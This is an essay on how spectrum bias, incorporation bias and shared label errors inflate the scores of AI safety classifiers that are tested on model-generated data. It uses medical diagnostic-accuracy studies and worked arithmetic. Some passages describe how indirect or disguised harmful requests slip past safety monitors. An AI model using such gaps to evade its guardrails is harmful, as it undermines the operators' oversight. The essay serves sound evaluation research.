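# Incorporation and Spectrum Bias in Safety Classifiers Tested on Model-Generated Data

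## Safety classifiers, generated test sets and the terms of diagnostic accuracy

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that reads a prompt to a language model, the response, or the whole exchange, and labels it harmful or acceptable. It is separate from the language model and tends to be small because it has to run on every message. Operators differ in what they need it to flag. A general chatbot may have to refuse help with weapons, while a bank's chatbot may also have to avoid giving financial advice.

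Training a classifier takes hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. Language models increasingly write these examples, and many developers then test the classifier on more examples from the same model. A high score could mean that the classifier recognises harm, but it could also mean that the classifier has learned the model's style or reproduces errors in the model's labels.

Medical researchers have long studied why a diagnostic test can perform very well in a study and then less well in the clinic. Several of the errors they have named are also relevant to safety classifiers. Spectrum bias arises when the mix of easy and hard cases in the study differs from the mix in use. Incorporation bias arises when researchers use the result of the test under study to help decide who counts as ill. Verification bias arises when that result affects which cases get a true diagnosis, or which of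 two unequal diagnostic procedures they get.

### From written policy to test score

Real harmful examples are hard to obtain. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes building filters for two applications at the bank JPMorgan, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot that answers common questions. It names the shortage of harmful examples as a major obstacle and notes that human annotation at the necessary scale is often infeasible. Before an application launches, there are no logs to draw on. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) faced this problem in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, when they built a filter for off-topic prompts at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They also point out that real data can be too sensitive to use. For the worst kinds of harm, collecting real examples would mean leaving a capable model open to people who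 want to do damage, and then storing its responses.

So developers generate the data, usually in the order that Chua and colleagues followed. They first wrote a policy that defined a prompt as off-topic if it fell outside the scope set by the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the language model. They then set up the generator, which is the language model that writes the examples, together with its prompts and filters. Their model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They varied the subject matter, prompt length, random seed words and sampling settings, and produced more than two million pairs of system prompt and user prompt.

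Developers label a generated example according to the instruction that produced it, so the text returned for an off-topic request is labelled "off-topic" even if it is on topic. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a method for training filters on custom policies, offers indirect evidence of how often such mismatches occur. A classifier trained on raw generated examples got 58% of a human-curated test set right, compared with 85% when the method's filtering step was used.

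Most pipelines therefore add a filter, usually another model. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), several language models judge each example, and the pipeline drops it unless a majority confirms its label. This removes mislabelled text, but also correctly labelled harmful text that the judges are too weak to recognise. If the developer sets the test examples aside only after filtering, the test will also lack those cases.

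In the last step, the developer shuffles the pool, trains on one part and tests on the rest. Chua and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on 17,201 held-out pairs from the same GPT-4o output. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of bad cases caught and the share of flags that are right. The same classifier scored 0.72 on JailbreakBench, a public collection of attack prompts and ordinary ones. Some of that drop must come from the change of task, since they paired each JailbreakBench prompt with a random system prompt and counted attacks as off-topic.

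Let G be the distribution of examples the pipeline produces, each a text x with a pipeline label y, and let f be the classifier. The 0.99, measured on a random held-out split, estimates the probability that f(x) = y for a new example drawn from G. This is useful because a classifier that had merely memorised its training examples would fail the test. But the operator wants the probability that f(x) = y\*, where x comes from live traffic and y\* is the label that the policy, correctly applied, would give. The split uses the pipeline's texts instead of live traffic and the pipeline's labels instead of correct ones. A larger test set corrects neither problem and only makes the estimate of performance on G more precise.

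### How two recent papers built their test sets

Lakara and colleagues generated their training data and tested on different data. Their generator writes harmful queries, a second model guesses which of two texts is synthetic, and a third step rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the features that distinguish synthetic text from real text. For a filter against prompt injection (text meant to make a model ignore its instructions), they combined 500 of these machine-written harmful queries with 500 harmless ones that people had typed into the search engine. A classifier could do very well on a random split of that pool by detecting machine-written text rather than harm.

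There is evidence for this worry. When the researchers let the second model's prompt evolve along with the generator's, the second model drifted from telling real text from synthetic to telling safe text from harmful, because the two distinctions coincided in their data. They then froze its prompt. The validation set they used to choose the best version of each classifier still contained synthetic examples, but the test sets contained only real queries with human labels: 467 safe and 114 unsafe for prompt injection, and 154 safe and 46 unsafe for an off-topic filter. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.92 on the first and 0.66 on the second. The researchers give no matching scores on generated text, so the size of any gap between performance on real and generated text is unknown.

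Mazza and Levi tested classifiers on both human-curated and generated examples. Their training pipeline first picks a label, with even odds, and then prompts GPT-5-mini to write a borderline example that fits it. An "advocate" model defends the label to two judge models for up to two rounds. If the judges do not both accept the label, the generator revises the example or eventually discards it. For each of four tasks, Mazza and Levi built one test set from human-curated examples and another with a procedure similar to the training pipeline. The generated set came from a separate run with new seeds and topics, and a human annotator verified every example, so it is a stricter test than a random split. The table compares the accuracy of their best classifier, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, with that of GPT-4.1, a larger model that was not trained on the generated data.

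| Task | Fine-tuned, human-curated set | Fine-tuned, generated set | GPT-4.1, human-curated set | GPT-4.1, generated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Employee privacy | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Plan verification | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Health advice | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On privacy and health advice, the fine-tuned classifier does ten or eleven points better on generated text, but GPT-4.1, which never saw the training data, gains even more. Those generated sets are probably just easier or more cleanly labelled. Plan verification does suggest that the classifier benefits when its training and test data come from the same pipeline, because the generated set is much harder than the human-curated one for GPT-4.1 but slightly easier for the classifier. However, this is one task out of four, with 124 generated examples and 164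 human-curated ones. The human-curated set is also not a sample of real use, since an annotator made half of it by inserting faults into sound plans.

### The same design as a diagnostic study

*The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (EQUATOR Network, 2015) covers any medical study that evaluates a diagnostic test against a reference standard. The index test is the test under evaluation, and the reference standard, or gold standard, is the procedure that decides who has the target condition. For a safety classifier, the index test is the classifier at a fixed threshold, the target condition is harmfulness under the written policy, and the reference standard is whatever produced the labels. Each exchange takes the place of a patient and counts as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

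| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive | false positive |
| **Let through** | false negative | true negative |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags, or true positives divided by the total of the first column. Specificity is the share of truly harmless cases that it lets through, or true negatives divided by the total of the second column. Positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, or true positives divided by the total of the top row.

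Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is a poor summary of the table. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) decline to use it in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, because a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate for a disease that one person in a thousand has. The same problem appears in the off-topic results of Lakara and colleagues, where the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.76 and the same small model without fine-tuning had 0.77. Because 77% of the test queries were safe, a filter that let everything through would also have an accuracy of 0.77, and its macro F1 would be 0.44, the same as the untuned model's.

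The analogy with medicine is loose in places. A tumour exists regardless of the hospital's records, whereas harmfulness depends on how the policy defines it. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a language-model classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations and found that 0.21% concerned mental health under a narrow definition and 4.9% under a broad one. Doctors also give diagnostic tests to people who already have symptoms, while a safety classifier runs on everyone, which makes it closer to a screening test. Unlike diseases, human attackers also study the test in order to evade it.

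### Who gets into the study, and what a flag is worth

Kohn and colleagues distinguish two ways of recruiting patients. In a case-control study, the investigator samples sick and healthy people separately and decides how many of each to include. In a cross-sectional study, the investigator takes everyone who meets a criterion that does not depend on the diagnosis, such as arriving with back pain, and finds out afterwards who is ill. Both designs can yield sensitivity and specificity, but only the cross-sectional design yields a meaningful positive predictive value, because the investigator sets the proportion of sick people in a case-control study.

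Their example is a study of how well a "classic triad" of fever, spine pain and neurological deficit predicts spinal epidural abscess, a rare infection. The investigators had 63 cases and chose two controls for each. Five cases and one control had the triad, so the published positive predictive value was five in six, or 83%. By the same arithmetic, 32% of emergency patients with spine pain and no triad would have an abscess, which is absurd. Both percentages result from the choice of two controls per case.

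A generated test set is a case-control study, because the developer chooses how many harmful and harmless examples it contains. The numbers are usually equal, as they were for both Chua and colleagues and Mazza and Levi. Any precision figure from an equally divided set applies to a setting in which half the inputs are harmful.

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. If p is the prevalence, the share of exchanges that are truly harmful, then

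positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half harmful, its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is 99%. If only 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million exchanges the same classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8.7%. For at least half of its flags to be correct at this prevalence, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. A small test cannot establish that, because even with no false positives on 467 safe queries, the true rate could still be around 0.6%.

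The share of exchanges that are harmful varies with the product and the policy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict another model's misbehaviour, uses a figure of roughly 8% for malicious queries in deployment. At that rate, 89% of the classifier's flags in the example above would be correct. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of attempts to bypass models' safety training, assumes that benign prompts far outnumber attacks, so it measures detection at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), GPT-4.1 detected hidden manipulation in model outputs with high precision on a balanced set, but its precision collapsed when the prevalence fell to 5%.

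McBain and colleagues, for example, used a cross-sectional design, drawing 370 conversations at random from their corpus and having two people code each one. The classifier's sensitivity was 87%, its specificity 95% and its positive predictive value 67%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value on a balanced test set would have been about 95%.

### Earlier uses of the analogy

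Others have already carried parts of this framework over to language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a language model that grades answers as an imperfect test with a sensitivity and a specificity, and applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in epidemiology in 1978. In the terms used here, the correction recovers the true prevalence from the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags:

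prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The closest published mapping of diagnostic accuracy terms is in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026). Its index test is a language-model judge that identifies overconfident medical answers, and its reference standard includes a panel of blinded clinicians. Against the clinicians, the judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. The study draws on *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), which extends STARD. Nobody appears to have applied the concepts of spectrum, incorporation and verification bias together to safety classifiers tested on model-generated data.

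The existing work assumes that a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the cases change, and such a test set puts that assumption in doubt. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, concludes that precision changes with prevalence but that the ranking of the tools carries over to any deployment. The algebra is right if the assumption holds. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs the same assumption. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction remains valid on a different test set when the judge's output depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, and epidemiologists have long warned against applying it indiscriminately. At low prevalence, even a small error in specificity can make the estimate unusable. In the worked example, the flag rate is 1.094% and the formula correctly returns a prevalence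 of 1 in 1,000 with a specificity of 99%, but with a specificity of 98.9% the estimate is below zero.

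## Spectrum bias: how the mix of test cases sets the score

A diagnostic test can detect most cases of a disease in one group of patients and miss many in another. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study with too narrow a range of people with or without the disease can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice. Later writers took the term "spectrum bias" from the 1978 paper's discussion of the patient spectrum. The paper did not use the term, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin note in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016).

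A spectrum effect is a real difference in accuracy between subgroups. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs et al., 1992) measured one for the dipstick test for urinary tract infection, using 366 consecutive patients at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. The test's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients whom doctors had judged more likely than not to have an infection, and 56% among the other 259. The 56% estimate is rough, with a confidence interval reaching 79%.

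This effect leads to spectrum bias when a study's mix of cases doesn't match the intended use. For example, a hospital might measure the dipstick only on patients with typical symptoms and then rely on the 92% for everyone. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed dropping the word "bias", and Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer "effect", because the variation is inherent in the test.

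Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define bias differently, using the term only when the difference between subgroups also changes the likelihood ratios. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and it determines how far a positive result should raise the estimated probability of disease. In their data on 1,781 women who had cervical smears, sensitivity was 70% at routine screening and 93% in referral clinics, but specificity was 94% at screening and only 60% in the clinics. A positive smear was therefore much weaker evidence in the clinics, with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 12.3. Part of that gap arose because the people reading the slides normally knew the patient's history. When pathologists read the slides without it, the ratios were 3.9 in the clinics and 9.0 at screening.

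### Why accuracy depends on the cases

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Doctors diagnose diabetes when a person's true fasting glucose is at or above 7.0 mmol/L, but a blood test only estimates it with some error. Someone far above the threshold will almost always test positive, while someone just above it could easily test negative. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many people with diabetes are close to the threshold, and specificity depends on how many people without diabetes are close to it.

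In the simulations, 20% of people have the disease. When X follows a single bell curve, many people are near the threshold, and the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When X has two separate humps, one for the ill and one for the healthy, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 99%. Researchers can create two humps by recruiting patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

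This can change what a doctor should do. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each in a case-control study, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If one patient in ten has an infection, 78% of positive results are correct under the first pair of figures and 50% under the second.

Kohn and colleagues give a real example involving people without the disease. Doctors can test for acute heart failure by measuring BNP, a hormone that tends to be higher in people with heart failure. One study of breathless emergency patients included 842 who did not have acute heart failure. Of these, 72 had a chronic weakness of the left side of the heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their average BNP was 346 pg/mL, compared with 110 for the other 770, and the cut-off for a positive result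 was 100. The test's specificity was 76% with these 72 patients included and would have been about 82% without them. The study was right to include them, because emergency doctors see such patients and have to tell them apart from people with acute heart failure.

### The subgroup formula

Suppose each harmful case belongs to exactly one subgroup. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the subgroups' shares of all harmful cases, and let Se₁, Se₂ and so on be the classifier's sensitivity in each. Then

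overall sensitivity = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + …

Specificity works the same way, using subgroups of the harmless cases. In the heart-failure study, 770 of the patients without the disease (91.4%) were easier to classify and 72 (8.6%) were harder. The published specificity was 82% for the easier patients and about 76% overall, which implies that the test correctly cleared only about 12% of the harder ones (0.914 × 82% + 0.086 × 12% ≈ 76%).

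A single published sensitivity is thus an average that depends on who was in the study. Willis (2008) warns doctors in *Spectrum bias* that studies tend to report averages across broad populations, whereas a doctor usually needs the figure for the patient's subgroup. The operator of a safety classifier usually does want an average, but one weighted by how often each kind of case appears in its own traffic.

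The following table uses invented numbers for a classifier that screens prompts. The shares add up to 100% separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Prompts | Classified correctly | Share of test set | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, explicit | 99% | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful, indirect | 85% | 15% | 40% |
| Harmful, disguised | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| Harmless, everyday | 99.9% | 20% | 97% |
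| Harmless, sensitive topic | 95% | 30% | 2.9% |
| Harmless, borderline | 80% | 50% | 0.1% |

On the test set, the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80 × 99% + 0.15 × 85% + 0.05 × 50%, or 94.5%. In use it is 78.7%, so the classifier misses 21.3% of harmful requests, almost four times its miss rate on the test set. Its accuracy within each subgroup is the same in both places.

For harmless prompts, the test understates the classifier's performance instead. Half of the harmless test prompts are borderline, so specificity is only 88.5% on the test set, compared with 99.7% in use. The test overstates the rate of false alarms more than fortyfold. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the test's sensitivity and specificity imply that 0.8% of flags would be correct, whereas the true figure is 23%. An operator who relied on the test would wrongly conclude that the classifier caught nearly everything and that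 it raised too many false alarms to be usable.

Public test sets also vary in this way. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for several safety tasks, and the test sets it uses include SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest. SimpleSafetyTests contains unambiguous safety prompts, while XSTest targets over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that look risky. A classifier's scores on sets like these can differ widely, and neither score may be a good guide to its performance on a particular product.

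### Differences between kinds of harmful text

A real classifier's detection rate can differ between subgroups as much as in the invented example. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 988 model responses in which people checked the severity level of each harmful one. For invasion of privacy, for example, level 1 is general discussion, level 2 is general instruction, level 3 is detailed instruction and level 4 is instruction someone could act on directly. WildGuard, an openly available classifier, detected 6.5% of harmful responses at level 1, 50.0% at level 2, 86.0% at level 3 and 83.4% at level 4. Its overall detection rate was 65.2%. On a test set with only levels 3 and 4, that rate would have been between 83% and 86%.

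Some caution is warranted about the level 1 figure, because other policies may treat such responses as acceptable. Yin and colleagues found that training on level 1 examples made their classifier worse on other benchmarks, so they excluded those examples from its training data for the safe-or-unsafe decision. The resulting classifier detected only 19.3% of level 1 responses. Even without level 1, the gap between levels 2 and 3 is 36 points for WildGuard and 20 points for their classifier.

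WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers, did best at level 3, although under the glucose model level 4 should be easiest because it is furthest from the threshold. Yin and colleagues suspect that this is related to training data, since most of WildGuard's examples fall into levels 3 and 4. They also found that the probability a classifier assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly related to severity. A developer therefore cannot assume that cases of extreme harm are all easy to classify, or that the classifier's scores will identify the hard ones.

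The mix can change which classifier looks best. ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, detected slightly more than GPT-4o at levels 2, 3 and 4, but GPT-4o was ahead overall, by 76.5% to 75.5%, because it detected more at level 1. These gaps are too small to establish which is better. Still, a ranking of tools is only guaranteed to carry over to another deployment if the mix of cases stays the same or one tool is better in every subgroup, which is a problem for the conclusion in *HALLMARK* that a ranking carries over to any deployment.

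A classifier's score depends on the topics of the test cases as well as their severity. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares classifiers at thresholds that allow each to flag at most 5% of safe items. Shieldstral-1.0-3B caught 65.7% of harmful responses overall, but in non-sexual child safety, no classifier except Iris Content Guard itself caught more than 42%. A developer who generates equal numbers of examples for every topic will therefore get a different score from one who follows the proportions in traffic.

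The same request can also be easy or hard to catch depending on its wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests with the same intent, using a language model to write the missing versions. All four text classifiers flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, and some flagged far more. The language model behind the classifiers refused nearly all the blunt requests but answered about half of the indirect ones. A test made up of blunt requests therefore gives classifiers their highest scores for catching requests that would have done little harm anyway.

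### How generation narrows the range of cases

Case-control studies often include people whose diagnosis is clearer than in ordinary practice. Newman and Kohn, in the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, explain that this happens because such studies do not begin with people whose condition is unknown. A generated test set has the same weakness, because the label is usually chosen before the text is written. Developers of medical AI often use case-control data for a first validation because it is convenient, but Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that forcing patients into two groups can leave out the other illnesses and look-alike conditions that make real patients difficult to diagnose.

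A generator told to write a harmful request can do so most easily by stating the harm openly. People who compile test sets do something similar. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), openly incriminating wording is unusually common in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. A generator given such collections as examples is likely to copy their wording as well as their topics.

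Generated text can also be too uniform in style. Karne found that a style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut for the classifier. After training on ordinary harmless prompts and harmful requests at all three levels of bluntness, a classifier started to flag harmless prompts merely because they were indirect. Adding harmless prompts at all three levels removed most of these false alarms. A random held-out split of the first training pool would have hidden the problem, because the indirect prompts in the test examples would have been harmful too.

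Filtering removes ambiguous cases, which can raise a test's measured accuracy. Kohn and colleagues describe two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with 146 patients in total, that found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, with 183 patients, found 70% and 89%. It enrolled patients consecutively and required the person doing the scan to call every scan positive or negative, whereas the first two may have left out unclear scans. Pavlou and colleagues report a comparison that isolates the effect better, from a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries. The area under the curve, which is the probability that the test ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one, was 0.93 when the researchers counted every unreadable result as an error. It was 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled those results in other ways, including leaving them out.

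In those studies, the index test gave the unclear result. When model judges filter generated examples, the uncertainty is in the reference standard. The effect on the score is similar if text that divides the judges also tends to fool the classifier. If the judges in the invented example had rejected every disguised request, the classifier's measured sensitivity would have risen from 94.5% to 96.8%. Medical researchers can address this problem by keeping unclear results in the study and reporting them as a third category beside positive and negative. A developer could likewise keep the disputed examples, have people label them and report the score on them separately.

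Even a pipeline designed to find hard examples can lose some. Yin and colleagues replaced easy training responses with ones that an early version of their classifier had wrongly labeled safe. But generators make mistakes, and some of these new responses were in fact harmless, so the researchers also ran them through WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. If both models labeled a new response safe, the researchers restored the old one. The training data therefore left out any new harmful response that all three classifiers labeled safe. The test set does not have this gap because people checked it.

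Finally, a generator may refuse to write some content. Karne's rewriting model refused the most sensitive categories, and the study excluded them. Yin and colleagues found it hard to get harmful responses from publicly available models by prompting alone, so they fine-tuned Llama 3 on 300 harmful examples until it complied. Without this step, a developer may have no examples of the harms that matter most.

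Many developers deliberately make their harmless test cases harder than ordinary traffic. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o write innocent sentences containing alarming words, such as one about a programmer who killed a process. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones set in realistic educational, journalistic or clinical contexts, and Mazza and Levi asked their generator for borderline cases, both harmful and harmless. Hard harmless cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but if they make up most of the harmless half of a test, the measured specificity will be lower than it would be on ordinary traffic, as in the table.

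### What reweighting can repair

If the developer knows which subgroup each test example belongs to and how common each subgroup is in traffic, they can correct the estimate by using the traffic shares in the formula instead of the test set's shares. In the invented example, this changes the estimated sensitivity from 94.5% to the correct 78.7% without any new test data.

Simulations support this approach. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, generated artificial studies in which one patient characteristic both lowered a test's sensitivity and made the disease more common. Sensitivity appeared to fall as prevalence rose, even though prevalence itself had no effect on it. Subgroup analysis removed the false association. But a developer has to guess which features make a prompt hard to classify, whereas Lu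 and colleagues knew which characteristic to use because they had built it into their data.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, and Mulherin and Miller name sample size as the main limit on analysis by subgroup. If the invented test set contains 1,000 harmful prompts, only 50 are disguised, but they have to represent 30% of harmful traffic. Reweighting therefore widens the margin of error for overall sensitivity from about 1.4 percentage points either way to almost 5. The traffic shares are uncertain too. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful prompts, too few to estimate what shares are explicit, indirect or disguised.

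Reweighting cannot make up for a subgroup that is missing from the test. Suppose again that filtering has removed every disguised request. The explicit and indirect requests contribute 0.30 × 99% + 0.40 × 85%, or 63.7 percentage points, to sensitivity in use. The other 30% of harmful requests could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the developer can conclude only that sensitivity is between 63.7% and 93.7%. Reweighting the two remaining subgroups gives 91.0%, but that figure assumes that the classifier does as well on disguised requests as on the others, and in the example it is more than 12 points too high.

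A subgroup can also be in the test but contain unrealistic examples. The formula assumes that the classifier's sensitivity to disguised requests is the same in the test as in use. If it catches 50% of the disguised requests that a generator writes but only 20% of those that people write, its true sensitivity in use is 69.7%, but reweighting still gives 78.7%. Finer subgroups help only if the generator produced some realistic examples of each, and the boundaries between them may be hard to draw. Karne's human annotators, for instance, were less consistent at telling direct requests from blunt ones than at recognising indirect ones.

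A biased test can still be informative if the direction of the bias is clear. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a test with low specificity even among healthy medical students. It will give many false positives in a clinic, where people without the disease have other illnesses that resemble it. Similarly, a developer can reject a classifier that misses many explicit requests in a generated test, because it is unlikely to do better on disguised ones.

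## Incorporation bias and errors shared with the labels

The calculations so far assume that every test label is correct. When some labels are wrong, their effect on the score depends on whether the classifier tends to be wrong about the same items.

### When a test helps decide who is ill

Kohn and colleagues say a study has incorporation bias if the index test plays even a partial role in the diagnosis it is judged against. They give the example of a study that reported how well troponin T, a protein released into the blood by damaged heart muscle, predicted major cardiac events. One of those events was a heart attack, which the investigators defined by an elevated troponin T, so the test could hardly fail to detect heart attacks.

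Kohn and colleagues also count it as incorporation when the experts who make the final diagnosis can see the result of the test being evaluated. In the BNP study of breathless patients, two cardiologists decided who had acute heart failure. They saw the chest X-rays but not the BNP results, so their diagnoses were a fair standard for judging BNP but not X-rays. The investigators reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which mainly shows how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size.

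Such lapses may be common. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and found that the panel was blinded to the index test in 31% of them. Many of the others may have blinded the panel without reporting it, since 83% of the studies left out at least one important detail about the panel's methods.

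A developer introduces incorporation bias by showing annotators the classifier's verdict, by giving the classifier a vote on the panel of models that sets the labels, or by rechecking only the labels that the classifier disputes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect of showing annotators a model's labels. Crowdworkers marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when judged against the unaided labels and 0.79 when judged against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

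Some of that increase could reflect better labels, because the task was subjective and unaided annotators often disagreed. But the suggestions also changed the results in ways that would be hard to notice. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who had seen the suggestions found it in 19. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, the share of those choices that all five annotators endorsed rose from 8% to 38%. A developer who used annotator agreement as a quality check would have concluded that these labels were more reliable. A precise safety policy would probably leave less room for such influence than a list of conversational themes.

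### Labels that do not depend on the classifier's answer

Most generated test sets do not have incorporation bias, because the classifier's output is not used to assign the labels. They can still favour the classifier if their labels were produced in the same way as its training labels. In the pipelines described earlier, the test set and the classifier's thousands of training examples both take their labels from the instructions given to the generator. In other projects, one model labels both sets by reading finished texts, which may come from real users.

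A study has incorporation bias if the label on a test item could have changed had the classifier given the opposite answer. In the troponin study, a different test result could have changed the diagnosis from heart attack to something else. A label taken from the generator's instructions, or from a separate labelling model, would have stayed the same. The problem in those cases is that the reference standard is imperfect and its errors are correlated with the classifier's.

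The correlation can arise through training. Suppose that a generator, when prompted for harmful requests about burglary, often writes ordinary questions about how locks work, and the pipeline labels them harmful. A classifier trained on these examples learns to flag questions about locks, and it is scored as correct each time it flags a similar question in the test set. This can only happen if the label errors follow a pattern. The classifier cannot learn to repeat random errors, because nothing in the text predicts them, and such errors will usually lower its score.

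Models may also share errors without one having been trained on the other's labels. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had an average F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against those of the unaided annotators. The comparison cannot establish whether the two models misread the same passages or random errors in the human labels lowered both models' scores. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence that some models overrate text that they or related models wrote.

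The boundary is less clear when the model being tested also helped build the test. Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini to write and judge their examples, and also tested it as a classifier. For health advice, its accuracy was 73% on the human-curated set and 94% on the generated one, the largest gain among the seven models they had not fine-tuned. For repeated messages, however, its accuracy was slightly lower on the generated set, at 90% compared with 94%. These results do not show a consistent advantage, perhaps because a human annotator had verified the generated examples.

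Incorporation and shared errors need different remedies. Hiding the classifier's output from the people or models that set the labels prevents incorporation, but it doesn't remove shared errors from labels that were already set independently of that output. Incorporation mainly raises the score of the classifier whose verdicts influenced the labels, while errors learned from a pipeline can raise the score of every classifier trained on its data. A developer who compares one of those classifiers with an outside model may therefore pick the wrong one.

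### How shared errors change the score

Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, give the probability of each combination of results when two imperfect tests examine the same people. Their equations also work for a classifier and a set of labels. The symbols are as follows:

- p is the share of test items that are truly harmful.
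- Se and Sp are the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity.
- r₁ is the labels' sensitivity, the share of truly harmful items labelled harmful, and r₀ is their specificity, the share of truly harmless items labelled harmless.
- c₁ is the error covariance for harmful items. It equals the probability that the classifier and the label are both right about a harmful item, minus Se × r₁, which is what that probability would be if their errors were independent.
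- c₀ is the same quantity for harmless items: the probability that both are right, minus Sp × r₀.

The sensitivity that the developer measures is the share of items labelled harmful that the classifier flags:

apparent sensitivity = [p(Se × r₁ + c₁) + (1 − p)((1 − Sp)(1 − r₀) + c₀)] / [p × r₁ + (1 − p)(1 − r₀)].

The measured specificity is the share of items labelled harmless that the classifier lets through:

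apparent specificity = [p((1 − Se)(1 − r₁) + c₁) + (1 − p)(Sp × r₀ + c₀)] / [p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p) × r₀].

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, half of them harmful. The classifier has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, so it misses 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. The labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so they are wrong about 50 harmful items and 25 harmless ones.

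If the errors are independent, both covariances are zero, the apparent sensitivity is 76.3%, and the apparent specificity is 83.3%. These figures make the classifier look worse than it is, because its correct answers count as errors whenever the label is wrong.

Now suppose the errors overlap as much as possible, so that the classifier is wrong about all 75 mislabelled items. The covariances are then at their upper limits, 0.08 for harmful items and 0.045 for harmless ones. Of the 475 items labelled harmful, the classifier flags 425, for an apparent sensitivity of 89.5%. Of the 525 labelled harmless, it lets through 500, for an apparent specificity of 95.2%. The developer sees only 75 of the classifier's 150 mistakes.

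The developer could not detect this from the results alone. Perfect labels and a classifier with a true sensitivity of 89.5% and a true specificity of 95.2% would produce the same four counts. Once the total is fixed, the counts provide only three independent numbers. The formulas have seven unknowns, so Ling and colleagues need outside information about at least four of them.

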